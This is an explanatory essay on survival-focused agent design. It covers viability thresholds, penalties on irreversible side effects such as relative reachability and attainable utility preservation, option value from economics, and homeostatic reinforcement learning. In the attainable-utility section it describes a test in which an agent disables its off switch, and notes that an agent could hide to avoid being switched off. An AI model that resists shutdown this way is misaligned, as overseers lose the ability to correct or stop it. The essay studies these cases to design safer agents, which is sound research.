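A small error in a model can also make its conclusions about an endless future wrong. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a limit on a model's error over one step does not, in general, limit its error over infinitely many steps. A designer who overlooks a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident at each step at the charger will calculate that the robot can survive there forever with probability 1, when the true probability is 0.

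An agent that faces a constant hazard therefore needs some other aim. It can try to survive for a finite period, keep its total risk within a set limit, or give strict priority to maximizing its chance of survival.

### Does strict priority paralyse the agent?

Under strict priority, other goals only break ties, so the agent refuses any avoidable risk to survival, however small, even though the rule appears to avoid choosing a permitted level of risk. The robot survives with probability 1 if it stays at the charger and 0.99999 if it makes a single trip to position 1, so it will never leave, however large a prize lies one step away. An agent that can always reduce its risk a little further, perhaps by checking its sensors once more, will keep checking and never begin its task.

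A tiny change to the model can make the robot reckless instead of paralyzed. Suppose it also has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at every step, even at the charger. Every policy then has zero probability of surviving forever, so all policies tie on survival and the robot is free to go for the prize at position 4. Comparing expected lifetimes, or chances of surviving a long but finite period, would break the tie, but the robot would then stay at the charger again.

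Someone who thinks no gain could make up for a failure can accept the paralysis as correct. The objection is stronger when survival matters mainly for what it makes possible. The robot's owner bought it to do something, and if it never leaves its charger, it is no more useful than if its battery were dead.

One reply is to require the agent to survive with at least a threshold probability β, and to let it pursue its other goals among the policies that meet this requirement. This ends the paralysis, but the threshold is partly arbitrary. A threshold of 0.996 permits a return from position 2 with 4 units, while 0.997 forbids it. The agent also gives no weight to safety beyond the threshold, so at β = 0.99 it would accept a 1 per cent risk of failure for a trivial gain. Anyone who certifies a software agent as safe enough must also choose such a number, as must a designer who sets a penalty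 to match a permitted risk.

The threshold must also apply to the right period. If each trip needs only a 99 per cent chance of success, the robot is allowed to go to position 2 every time, and it will very probably fail within a thousand trips. Requiring a 99 per cent chance of surviving all thousand trips limits it to position 1, and those trips use up almost all of the 1 per cent risk allowance. The robot could instead use the same allowance for two trips to position 2 and about 260 to position 1, but it would then have to keep track of the risk it has already taken. If it resets the allowance after each trip it survives, its total risk is no longer limited.

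Ignoring very small differences in risk has a similar problem. A robot that disregards any difference of 0.001 percentage points or less will always make one more trip to position 1. After 100,000 trips, its chance of having survived them all is about 37 per cent.

A bounded horizon answers a different part of the objection by letting the agent compare policies that would all fail eventually. But strict priority still forbids any avoidable risk before the horizon ends, and the horizon gives the agent no reason to protect itself afterwards. Without slips, the robot that takes the prize is still working after five steps and fails on the sixth, so a five-step horizon would count the trip as perfectly safe.

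The horizon can also end when the agent completes a task. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies policies that maximize the probability of reaching a target before failure. If the target is the prize, the slipping robot has about a 98.7 per cent chance of reaching it if it goes back to recharge after an early slip, but it is certain to fail afterwards. Doyen and De Lara's definition allows a separate condition on the final state, and requiring the robot to finish at the charger would rule out the trip to the prize.

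## Irreversible change is not the same as lost viability

A rule against irreversible actions would also have kept the robot away from the prize at position 4. Once it arrives there with 2 units of charge, it can never return to position 3 with 3 units. But the rule would forbid many harmless actions too, because an action can be irreversible without putting survival at risk.

### Irreversible actions, doomed states and lost options

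An action is irreversible if the agent can no longer return to its earlier state. Suppose there is a one-way door between positions 1 and 2 on the robot's line, and a second charger at position 3. A robot that goes through the door can never return to the first charger, so the step is irreversible. But it can survive forever by recharging at position 3, and from there it can fetch the prize and come back.

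On the original line, without the door or the second charger, a robot that stands still at position 3 with 3 units left becomes doomed, although an onlooker would notice nothing.

If failure is permanent and each move has only one possible outcome, a step from the viability kernel into a doomed state is always irreversible. A robot that could get back into the kernel could go on surviving, so it would not have been doomed. But an irreversible step does not always lead to a doomed state, as the one-way door shows.

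Loss of options is a matter of degree. An irreversible action always prevents the agent from returning to the state it left, and it may make nearly all other states unreachable too. An agent can also lose options by doing nothing, for instance if somebody else removes the prize while the robot sits at its charger.

| What happens | Can the earlier state come back? | Can the robot survive? | What the robot loses |
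|---|---|---|---|
| It steps from the charger to position 1 | Yes | Yes | Only time |
| It goes through the one-way door | No | Yes | The first charger and position 1 |
| It stands still at position 3 with 3 units | No | No | Everything but its last two steps |
| It deletes its owner's only database | No | Yes | Any task that needs the data |
| It waits while somebody removes the prize | No | Yes | The prize |

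The robot's kernel covers only the battery, so a safety filter built on it would allow the deletion. The designer can add the loss of the database to the failure set, and the filter would then block the deletion and any action that makes it unavoidable. But this works only for losses the designer has anticipated.

### The option value of waiting

Economists have worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic result in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) summarize it in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. An investor has a reason to delay an irreversible investment, even if waiting has a cost, when its benefits are uncertain and the investor can learn more about them by waiting.

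Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example with two decision dates. A firm can build a factory for $800, which will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10 per cent, the two plans are worth

Build now: 1,100 − 800 = $300

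Wait a year and build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (1,650 − 800)/1.1 ≈ $386

Building the factory now is profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more because the firm can decide not to build if the price falls, which would leave the factory worth only $550.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the general formula in terms of the later values of acting, A, and not acting, B:

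Option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the expected result if the agent learns the values before it chooses, and the second is the result if it has to choose on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an agent that learns something can always ignore it. For the factory, the difference is 425 − 300 = $125 next year, or about $113.6 today. Delay costs the firm about $27.3, which leaves Pindyck's $86. (Fisher treats his option value and Pindyck's as equivalent, but in this example they differ by the cost of delay.)

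The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if learning cannot resolve the ignorance. The result is also less clear-cut when the question is how much to invest rather than whether to invest at all. Some economists have argued that in that case the prospect of learning often fails to favour caution, while Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice.

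An owner could use the same reasoning to decide whether to keep a database for another month. But the calculation needs probabilities and values, and often nobody knows what a lost option would have been worth.

### Penalizing the loss of reachable states

Relative reachability avoids the need for such values by counting the states that an action puts out of reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that would walk around a vase instead of through it, without a designer having to mention vases. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability of ever getting from state x to state y. The penalty for an action that leads to state s is

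d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s′ is a baseline state used for comparison. The agent's reward falls by β times this penalty, where β is a weight the designer chooses. Another version of R also gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. But it would penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, since the agent can't return to the baseline in either case. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a small simulated room where a box blocked the agent's path. Pushing the box in any direction was irreversible. With the simpler penalty, the agent took the shortest route and jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

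The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the state at the start, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that step, and follow both branches forward to catch delayed effects.

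This baseline has a known weakness when doing nothing is itself harmful. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, the robot at position 3 with 3 units dies whether it stands still or steps towards the prize. If we count each combination of position and charge as a state, the step towards the prize puts only 2 states out of reach compared with standing still, but 12 compared with going home. In the layout with the one-way door, the harmless step through the door puts 6 states out of reach, so the measure penalizes it more than the step that kills the robot.

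The exact calculation also requires working out how reachable each state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues considered feasible only in very small simulated worlds.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were concerned that a designer may specify the wrong reward and find, after correcting it, that the agent has already destroyed what the right reward would have needed. Their method gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

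Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect starting with action a in state s. The agent divides the penalty by its total ability to collect the auxiliary rewards if it does nothing, then maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ times the result. The weight λ plays the same role as β. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble the right reward. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

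The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could greatly increase its future rewards by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalizing gains can hinder improvements that people want.

Even so, the simplest version of the method failed a test with an off switch. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before shutting down. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is close to 250. Turner and colleagues could correct this by giving the agent a model of its world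 and comparing outcomes several steps later.

The original method also gave no principled way to choose the weight λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ after each observed loss to keep the average loss near a target. This helps only if the agent and its owner can survive the early losses.

Neither method gives survival priority, since a large enough reward can outweigh either penalty. Krakovna and colleagues intended this, because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

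### Learning what cannot be undone

Both penalties require a lot of knowledge about the world. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, proposed learning reversibility from the order of events. If a glass is always whole before it is broken and never the other way round, breaking it is probably irreversible. They trained a model to put randomly chosen pairs of observations in chronological order, which requires no human labels.

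For a change from state s to state s′, the quantity to estimate is

(number of pairs in which s′ comes after s) / (number of all pairs of s and s′)

where the pairs come from recorded behaviour. A value near 1 suggests that the change is irreversible, and a value near 0.5 suggests that the agent can go back and forth. The agent can then either pay a penalty for actions that look irreversible or reject them outright.

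The estimate depends on what the agent usually does. If a robot opens a cupboard on every run and never closes it, opening the cupboard will look irreversible, although closing it would be easy. The estimate also doesn't measure whether a change matters, so a harmless irreversible change and a fatal one can receive the same score.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines this estimate with a rollback mechanism that returns the agent to an earlier state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this method alongside others, including some that learn a separate policy for getting back to the start. These recovery policies worked while mistakes were easy to reverse. As the researchers made the environment less reversible, every method that had to learn without outside resets, including the one with rollback, ended up in an irreversible trap. No recovery policy could get the agent out once the forces in the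 trap were too strong for its motors to overcome.

Software agents face a similar limit. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where some effects are permanent. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any form of rollback, and even fewer can undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions before an agent takes them. An action with an exact inverse gets full weight, one that can only be compensated for gets less, and one that permanently uses something up gets zero.

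### Should an agent avoid irreversible actions?

If failure is permanent and outcomes are certain, an agent that never takes an irreversible action never moves from a viable state into a doomed one. This is an argument for avoiding irreversible actions that doesn't require computing the viability kernel. The agent still has to know which actions are irreversible, though, and it needs at least one reversible action in every state.

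The robot may have no reversible action. Suppose somebody puts it down at position 5 with a full battery. It can easily get home, but it can never again be at position 5 with a full battery, because a robot that starts from the charger gets there with at most 1 unit left. Every action, including standing still, is therefore irreversible, and a strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid the robot from going home to recharge.

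The same problem arises whenever the state description includes something that only gets worse, such as wheel wear. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. An afternoon spent playing tennis, for example, cannot be recovered. A usable rule has to specify which irreversible changes matter, and that requires a judgement about whose losses should count.

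Many irreversible actions are also worth taking. A robot that refuses to go through the one-way door gives up the prize and gains no safety. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642. At $600, building now is worth $500 and waiting is worth about $477, although the investment is just as irreversible as before.

Waiting can close options too. Pindyck gives the examples of a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire and a market with room for only one firm. In climate policy, a government that delays cutting emissions may avoid spending money it couldn't recover, but it also allows warming that may be irreversible. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and argues that early precautions may be the better way to keep options open.

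In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may be unable to tell which choice is cautious. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no method of choosing can guarantee a good result. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. It proves that, if lessons from one state carry over to similar states, both the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help tend to zero. However, this guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers no protection if the mentor would choose the wrong action.

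## Homeostatic reward, or learning to keep internal variables near a set point

The viability kernel and the penalties on irreversible change both restrict what an agent may do to get rewards, but neither explains where the rewards come from. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives them from the agent's needs.

### From Hull's drive reduction to a formula

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed the basic idea in 1943, which is that a bodily need produces a drive and an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces that drive. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several facts counted against it. Animals eat and drink before they have any measurable deficit. People work for money, which doesn't by itself reduce a bodily need. Rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went straight into the stomach, although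 both should relieve hunger.

In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning to answer these objections. Let hᵢ be the current value of an internal variable, such as blood glucose or body temperature, and hᵢ* its set point. The drive is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where H stands for all the internal variables together, the sum runs over those variables, and m and n are numbers that determine the shape of the function. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its homeostatic reward is the fall in drive:

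r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. An animal that is 3 units short of food has a drive of 9. Eating one unit lowers the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 5, and eating three units lowers it to 0, which gives a reward of 9. Eating six units leaves the animal 3 units above its set point, so the drive is still 9 and the reward is 0. Eating seven units raises the drive to 16, which gives a punishment (a reward of −7).

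The same food earns different rewards at different times because its reward depends on the agent's internal variables, so the agent has to learn from a state that includes those variables as well as its surroundings. Reinforcement learning also explains why people work for money. A learner values a state partly for the states it leads to, so money, like anything else that reliably predicts food, can acquire value before the food arrives.

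### Why maximizing reward minimizes deviation

The theory's central theorem is that an agent maximizing its homeostatic reward also keeps its discounted deviation from the set point as small as possible. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once as −D₁ and once as γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

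total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The policy that maximizes total reward is therefore the one that minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. A path that stops anywhere else, as at death, leaves an extra term for the final drive. The algebra also works for endless paths if the drive has an upper limit, and for uncertain outcomes if one takes the expected value of both sides. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for continuous time, where the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive falls.

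The robot on the line illustrates the theorem. Suppose its only internal variable is its battery charge, the set point is a full charge of 6, and the drive is the square of the shortfall. Suppose also that the robot never slips and there is no prize.

| What the robot does | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the charger | 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 |
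| Goes to position 1 and back | 1, 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Goes to position 3 and back | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 0 | 0 | −4.0 |

With discounting, the robot does best by staying at the charger, where its deviation is always zero. All three plans are worth the same without discounting (γ = 1), because the total reward is then the initial drive minus the final drive, however far the robot strays in between. On the longest trip, for example, the robot incurs punishments of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as its battery runs down, and the 25 it earns by recharging cancels them.

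Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to stay stable, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount. In the reviews that *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the problem "only arises in the proposed formalism". The reviewer had a point, because if the reward at each step were simply minus the drive, the total reward would be −55 for the long trip and 0 for staying at the charger, even without discounting. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the suggestion that theirs was the only explanation of discounting, but maintained that their theorem requires it.

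Another reviewer noted that the equivalence follows from how the paper defines reward and drive. The derivation uses no property of D, so if D measured the distance from a lethal body temperature, the same algebra would prove that a reward-maximizing agent stays as close to that temperature as it can. Whether maximizing reward is good for the animal depends on whether its set points and drive function are right.

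### The link to reward shaping

Designers of learning agents often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A robot that earns a reward only at the exit of a maze may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer might also reward each step that brings it closer. But the robot may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the exit. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state.

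A review by Yoshida and colleagues mentions that homeostatic reward is related to shaping. The relation becomes clear if Φ is minus the drive:

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The part in square brackets has Ng's form, so it doesn't affect which policies are best. The rest is a penalty proportional to the drive after each step. An agent with homeostatic reward therefore has the same best policies as one that is only penalized at every step for being away from its set point, but it gets more useful feedback. If a starving agent eats a mouthful, that penalty is still large, while the homeostatic reward is positive, so the agent can learn that eating helped. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears and only the shaping is left, which is why the total reward no longer depends on the path.

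### What follows from the shape of the drive

The theorem holds for any drive function, but the theory's predictions about behaviour depend on m and n. With n = 4 and m = 2, one unit of food gives a reward of 1 to an animal that is 1 unit short, 5 to an animal 3 units short and 11 to an animal 6 units short. Rats behave similarly in experiments where each successive portion of food requires more lever presses than the last. They press for longer before giving up if they are hungrier or if the portions are larger.

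One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the animal that is 3 units short of food is also 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4, and one unit of food lowers it to about 16.5. The reward for eating is therefore 1.9, down from 5 when it lacked only food. The reward for a unit of water would be 5.6, so the animal should drink first. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which thirst weakened responses for food, hunger weakened responses for water, and a greater appetite for calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

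The animal is also averse to risk. If it is short only of food, getting one unit for certain gives a reward of 5, but an even chance of two units or nothing gives an average reward of 4. In a simulation, Keramati and Gutkin gave an agent a choice between two compartments that supplied the same average amount of energy, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

These results hold only if n > m > 1. With a single need, the drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m, which rises ever more steeply only if n > m. This steepening produces both the effect of deprivation and the aversion to risk. Competition between needs requires m > 1, because at m = 1 each need contributes to the drive separately and thirst has no effect on the reward for eating. The 2011 paper misstates the condition as m > n > 2, which is the wrong way round for its own formula. The 2014 paper gives the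 right condition but misstates the case that produces straight-line (Euclidean) distance as m = n = 1, when it is m = n = 2.

The review by Yoshida and colleagues compares these properties with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The match is partial. An animal that is 3 units short of food gets a reward of −7 if it loses a unit and 5 if it gains one, so losses weigh more than gains, as in prospect theory. But the animal in the model also prefers a certain loss of one unit, at −7, to an even chance of losing two units or nothing, at −8 on average, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that people facing losses often prefer to gamble. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their drive function doesn't capture this difference between gains and losses.

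### Learning to respond before the need arises

Hull's theory could not explain why an animal would act before it had a deficit, or even create a deviation on purpose. Keramati and Gutkin's main example is a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham on ethanol, which lowers a rat's body temperature. The rats got a distinctive cue before each daily injection. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in response to the cue.

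The theorem explains why this could benefit the rat. Suppose the ethanol lowers the temperature by 2 units, the drive is the square of the deviation and γ is 0.9. If the rat does nothing, its drive is 0 after the cue and 4 after the ethanol, for a discounted sum of 3.6. If it first warms up by 1 unit, its drive is 1 both times, for a discounted sum of 1.9. The result depends on the shape of the drive. If the drive were the size of the deviation, doing nothing would give 1.8 and warming up would still give 1.9, so the rat would have no reason to respond to the cue.

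Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could either warm up at the cue or do nothing, and the agents gradually learned to warm up. The researchers built in the warming response and chose how each option would change the temperature. The simulation therefore shows that homeostatic reward can produce this pattern of learning, but the evidence that something similar happens in animals comes from the rats.

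A rival theory, incentive salience, holds that an animal's present need adjusts the value it has learned to attach to a cue. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this cannot explain the rats' response, because their temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so they have no present need that could adjust its value. One *eLife* reviewer disagreed, writing that a response produced by learned value, without a present deficit, is exactly what incentive salience means. The experiment doesn't decide between the two theories, since both sides accept that the rats learned what the cue predicts.

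### Taste as a forecast of what the body will receive

The rats that would not run for milk delivered into the stomach are a harder problem for the theory, because the formula for reward contains only the effect on the body. In a 1969 experiment, David McFarland found something similar with water. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water that they drank. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The animals that could drink soon switched to the yellow key and pecked it less and less as their thirst faded. The others never did switch. Yet when the animals stopped pecking depended only on the total amount of water they had received, whether by mouth or by tube.

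Keramati and Gutkin account for this by separating the actual change in the body, K, from the animal's estimate of it, K̂, which is based on taste and other sensations:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by K. Water that the animal cannot taste has an estimate of zero, so it earns no reward even though it relieves thirst. The model reproduced the behaviour of both groups, but Keramati and Gutkin had set the estimate for the stomach group to zero themselves. They also derived a testable prediction that if half of the water arrives by mouth and half by tube, the animal should end up with the same total amount but take longer to reach it.

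Using an estimate answers an objection to the theory, but the theorem then holds only as long as the animal's estimates are right. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, so an animal that overestimates its effect will seek it and gain no energy.

Editors at *eLife* had also asked how the theory could be true when people overeat and take drugs. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding simulations in which a very tasty food earns a fixed bonus T on top of the reward for reducing drive. With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrient in each portion, so a bonus of 2 on portions of 1 unit raises it by 1 unit. The simulated agents settled above their real set point. Any other fixed reward for an action that changes an internal variable would shift the set point in the same way.

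### Salt and dopamine

Appetite for salt is a cleaner test because the same taste can be pleasant or unpleasant. Rats normally avoid a strong salt solution, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes how they drink large amounts of it when short of sodium. The theory predicts this reversal, since salt moves a depleted animal towards its set point and a well-supplied one away from it.

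*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) compares the model with two earlier sets of experiments on rats. In one set, sodium-depleted rats could drink from two bottles for ten minutes. When the bottles held sodium chloride and potassium chloride, only about a tenth of what the rats drank was potassium chloride. When the bottles held sodium chloride and lithium chloride, which rats probably find similar in taste, they drank roughly equal amounts of each.

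The other experiments measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Many neuroscientists think short bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. When five depleted rats received ten infusions of sodium chloride into the mouth, their dopamine response was larger for the first five infusions than for the last five. Sodium and lithium produced a strong response, while potassium did not.

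Duriez and colleagues adjusted the set point, learning rate and several other parameters until their simulated rats drank the right share of potassium chloride. They did not fit the model to the dopamine recordings, so its match to them was not guaranteed. The simulated prediction errors shrank over the ten infusions, as did the rats' dopamine responses. The errors were positive for sodium and lithium but not potassium.

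This is better evidence than a match to only the data used to fit the model, but it is limited. Duriez and colleagues scaled both the recordings and the simulations so that the first response equalled 1. They found no statistically significant difference between the two, but with only five rats, even a sizeable difference might not have reached significance. They also assumed that sodium and lithium have the same estimated effect on the body, so the matching responses to the two salts are partly built in. Going beyond the existing data, they predict that depleted rats that have only lithium chloride should drink it eagerly at first, then lose interest as they learn that it does nothing for their sodium level.

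Animals seem able to correct their estimates in this way. The review by Yoshida and colleagues describes a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues that separated the taste of a fluid from its later effects on the body. Mice learned to prefer the fluids that rehydrated them better, and the researchers identified a pathway that carries information about fluid balance to the brain's dopamine system. This supports the claim that bodily needs influence reward learning, but it doesn't support one particular drive function over others, since many formulas would make water more rewarding to a thirsty mouse.

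### Allostasis and the free-energy account

Other theories, such as allostasis, explain anticipation without a separate reward signal. In allostasis, the body prepares for an expected demand by adjusting the set point. A rat that expects to be cooled would temporarily raise its target temperature and so warm up. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the set point stays fixed, and the rat warms up early because it has learned that doing so reduces its total deviation. Keramati and Gutkin suggest telling the theories apart by whether an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when it notices a cue for cold. Their theory predicts that it could, whereas they take allostasis to cover only reflexes such as shivering.

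The free-energy theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms act to avoid "surprising" states, meaning states in which members of their species are rarely found. The surprise of a state is −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding the organism in that state. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own theory by proposing that

p(H) is proportional to e^(−D(H))

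Surprise then equals the drive plus a constant, and the set point is the organism's most likely state. For a single variable with a squared drive, p is a bell curve. This form of p is a proposal, which Keramati and Gutkin do not derive from data on animals' actual internal states.

One of the *eLife* reviewers, writing as the free-energy principle's author, called it "a little self-evident" that reinforcement learning can be applied to homeostasis, and also criticized the theory's free parameters. If a modeller can choose m, n and γ to suit the data, calling an animal's behaviour optimal means less, because other values would have made different behaviour optimal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets m, n and the set points, which would make them facts about a species that researchers could in principle measure.

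### What trained agents have learned to do

Keramati and Gutkin's simulations were small, and their basic theory assumes that an agent's internal state stays fixed while the agent does nothing. Laurencon and colleagues point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Later researchers gave their agents bodies that use up resources and trained them with neural networks.

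Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained agents that had to control their own movements continuously to find what they needed. They compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, and rewarding the fall in drive worked best. This is consistent with the shaping term giving more useful feedback. A plain reward for catching food did not produce homeostasis, which makes sense because an agent that earns the same reward for every meal has no reason to stop eating.

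Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) worked on extending the method to more complex sensory input in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*. According to the review by Yoshida and colleagues, researchers have since trained homeostatic agents on camera images and combinations of senses, and have used the method in a physical robot. Some simulated agents learned to coordinate their whole bodies because they had to move to reach food, although they were not rewarded for movement itself. Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action, which worked better in complex environments than a single learner for all needs.

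Agents can also learn to prepare for shortages. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers minimized a combination of homeostatic deviation and a penalty for movement, and they began to stock up when resources were far apart. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores whether agents will help each other if the internal state of one affects the other's reward. Its agents have what it calls vulnerable bodies, meaning that they become less able to look after themselves as their condition worsens.

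These successes came in simulations where mistakes did not end the run. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, placed an agent in a square with two resources and gave it a set point for each. It started with very little of either and knew nothing about its surroundings or its own body. After about 3,000 steps, it no longer ran low on either resource, and by 14,000 steps it was walking directly to whichever it needed. Earlier, while it was still exploring, its internal levels had fallen below zero. The simulation continued, but an animal whose blood glucose fell to zero would have died.

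## Whether homeostatic reward protects survival

Keeping internal variables near their set points usually keeps an animal alive, but the theorem behind homeostatic reward is about deviation from those points, not survival. Reducing deviation can fail to protect survival when an agent can die, passes a point of no return, has several needs or misjudges what it has consumed. The small numerical examples for these cases are original calculations based on Keramati and Gutkin's formulas, while the experiments come from published work.

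### What death costs the agent

Suppose an agent dies at step T, when its drive is D_T, and gets no reward afterwards. Its total reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

A second agent could follow the same path up to step T and then live forever with its drive stuck at D_T. It gets no further reward because its drive never changes again, so homeostatic reward gives it the same total as the agent that died.

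An agent that dies in good condition receives no penalty for dying. If it starts at its set point and dies there in an accident, it scores 0. If it instead moves to a drive of 1 and stays there forever, it scores −1, which is worse than the accident. An animal that gets hungry between meals can also score worse by surviving. If its drive alternates between 1 and 0 forever, its total is about −0.53 with γ at 0.9, compared with 0 for dying straight after a meal.

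Homeostatic reward protects the robot better when death comes from the need itself. A robot that has run flat has a drive of 36, the square of its shortfall, while a working robot's drive is never above 25. Being frozen at 36 is worse than any way of carrying on, so a robot with no other reward will avoid running flat if it can. With γ at 0.9, going to position 4 and failing there lowers its discounted return by about 25.3. But if the prize gives an extra reward of more than about 34.6, the robot will go there and run flat. Even in this favourable case, homeostatic reward gives survival a heavy weight but not strict priority.

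The agent will also risk death to be more comfortable. Suppose a deviation of 5 is lethal and the drive is the squared deviation. The agent can stay at a deviation of 3 forever, or take a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at 5 and otherwise leaves it at 2 for good. Staying gives a drive of 9, while the gamble gives an average drive of 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.1, so the agent gambles. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that organisms avoid risky options because rare, severe deviations might threaten their lives. Their drive function discourages such gambles only to a limited extent, because the drive at the lethal point is finite.

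Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive leads to the same best policies as penalizing it at each step by the size of its drive, provided the agent lives forever. If the agent can die, rewarding the reduction is safer. Under the per-step penalty, death ends the penalties, so it is scored like perfect health from then on. Under the reward for reducing drive, an agent that starves to death is scored as if it had stayed starving.

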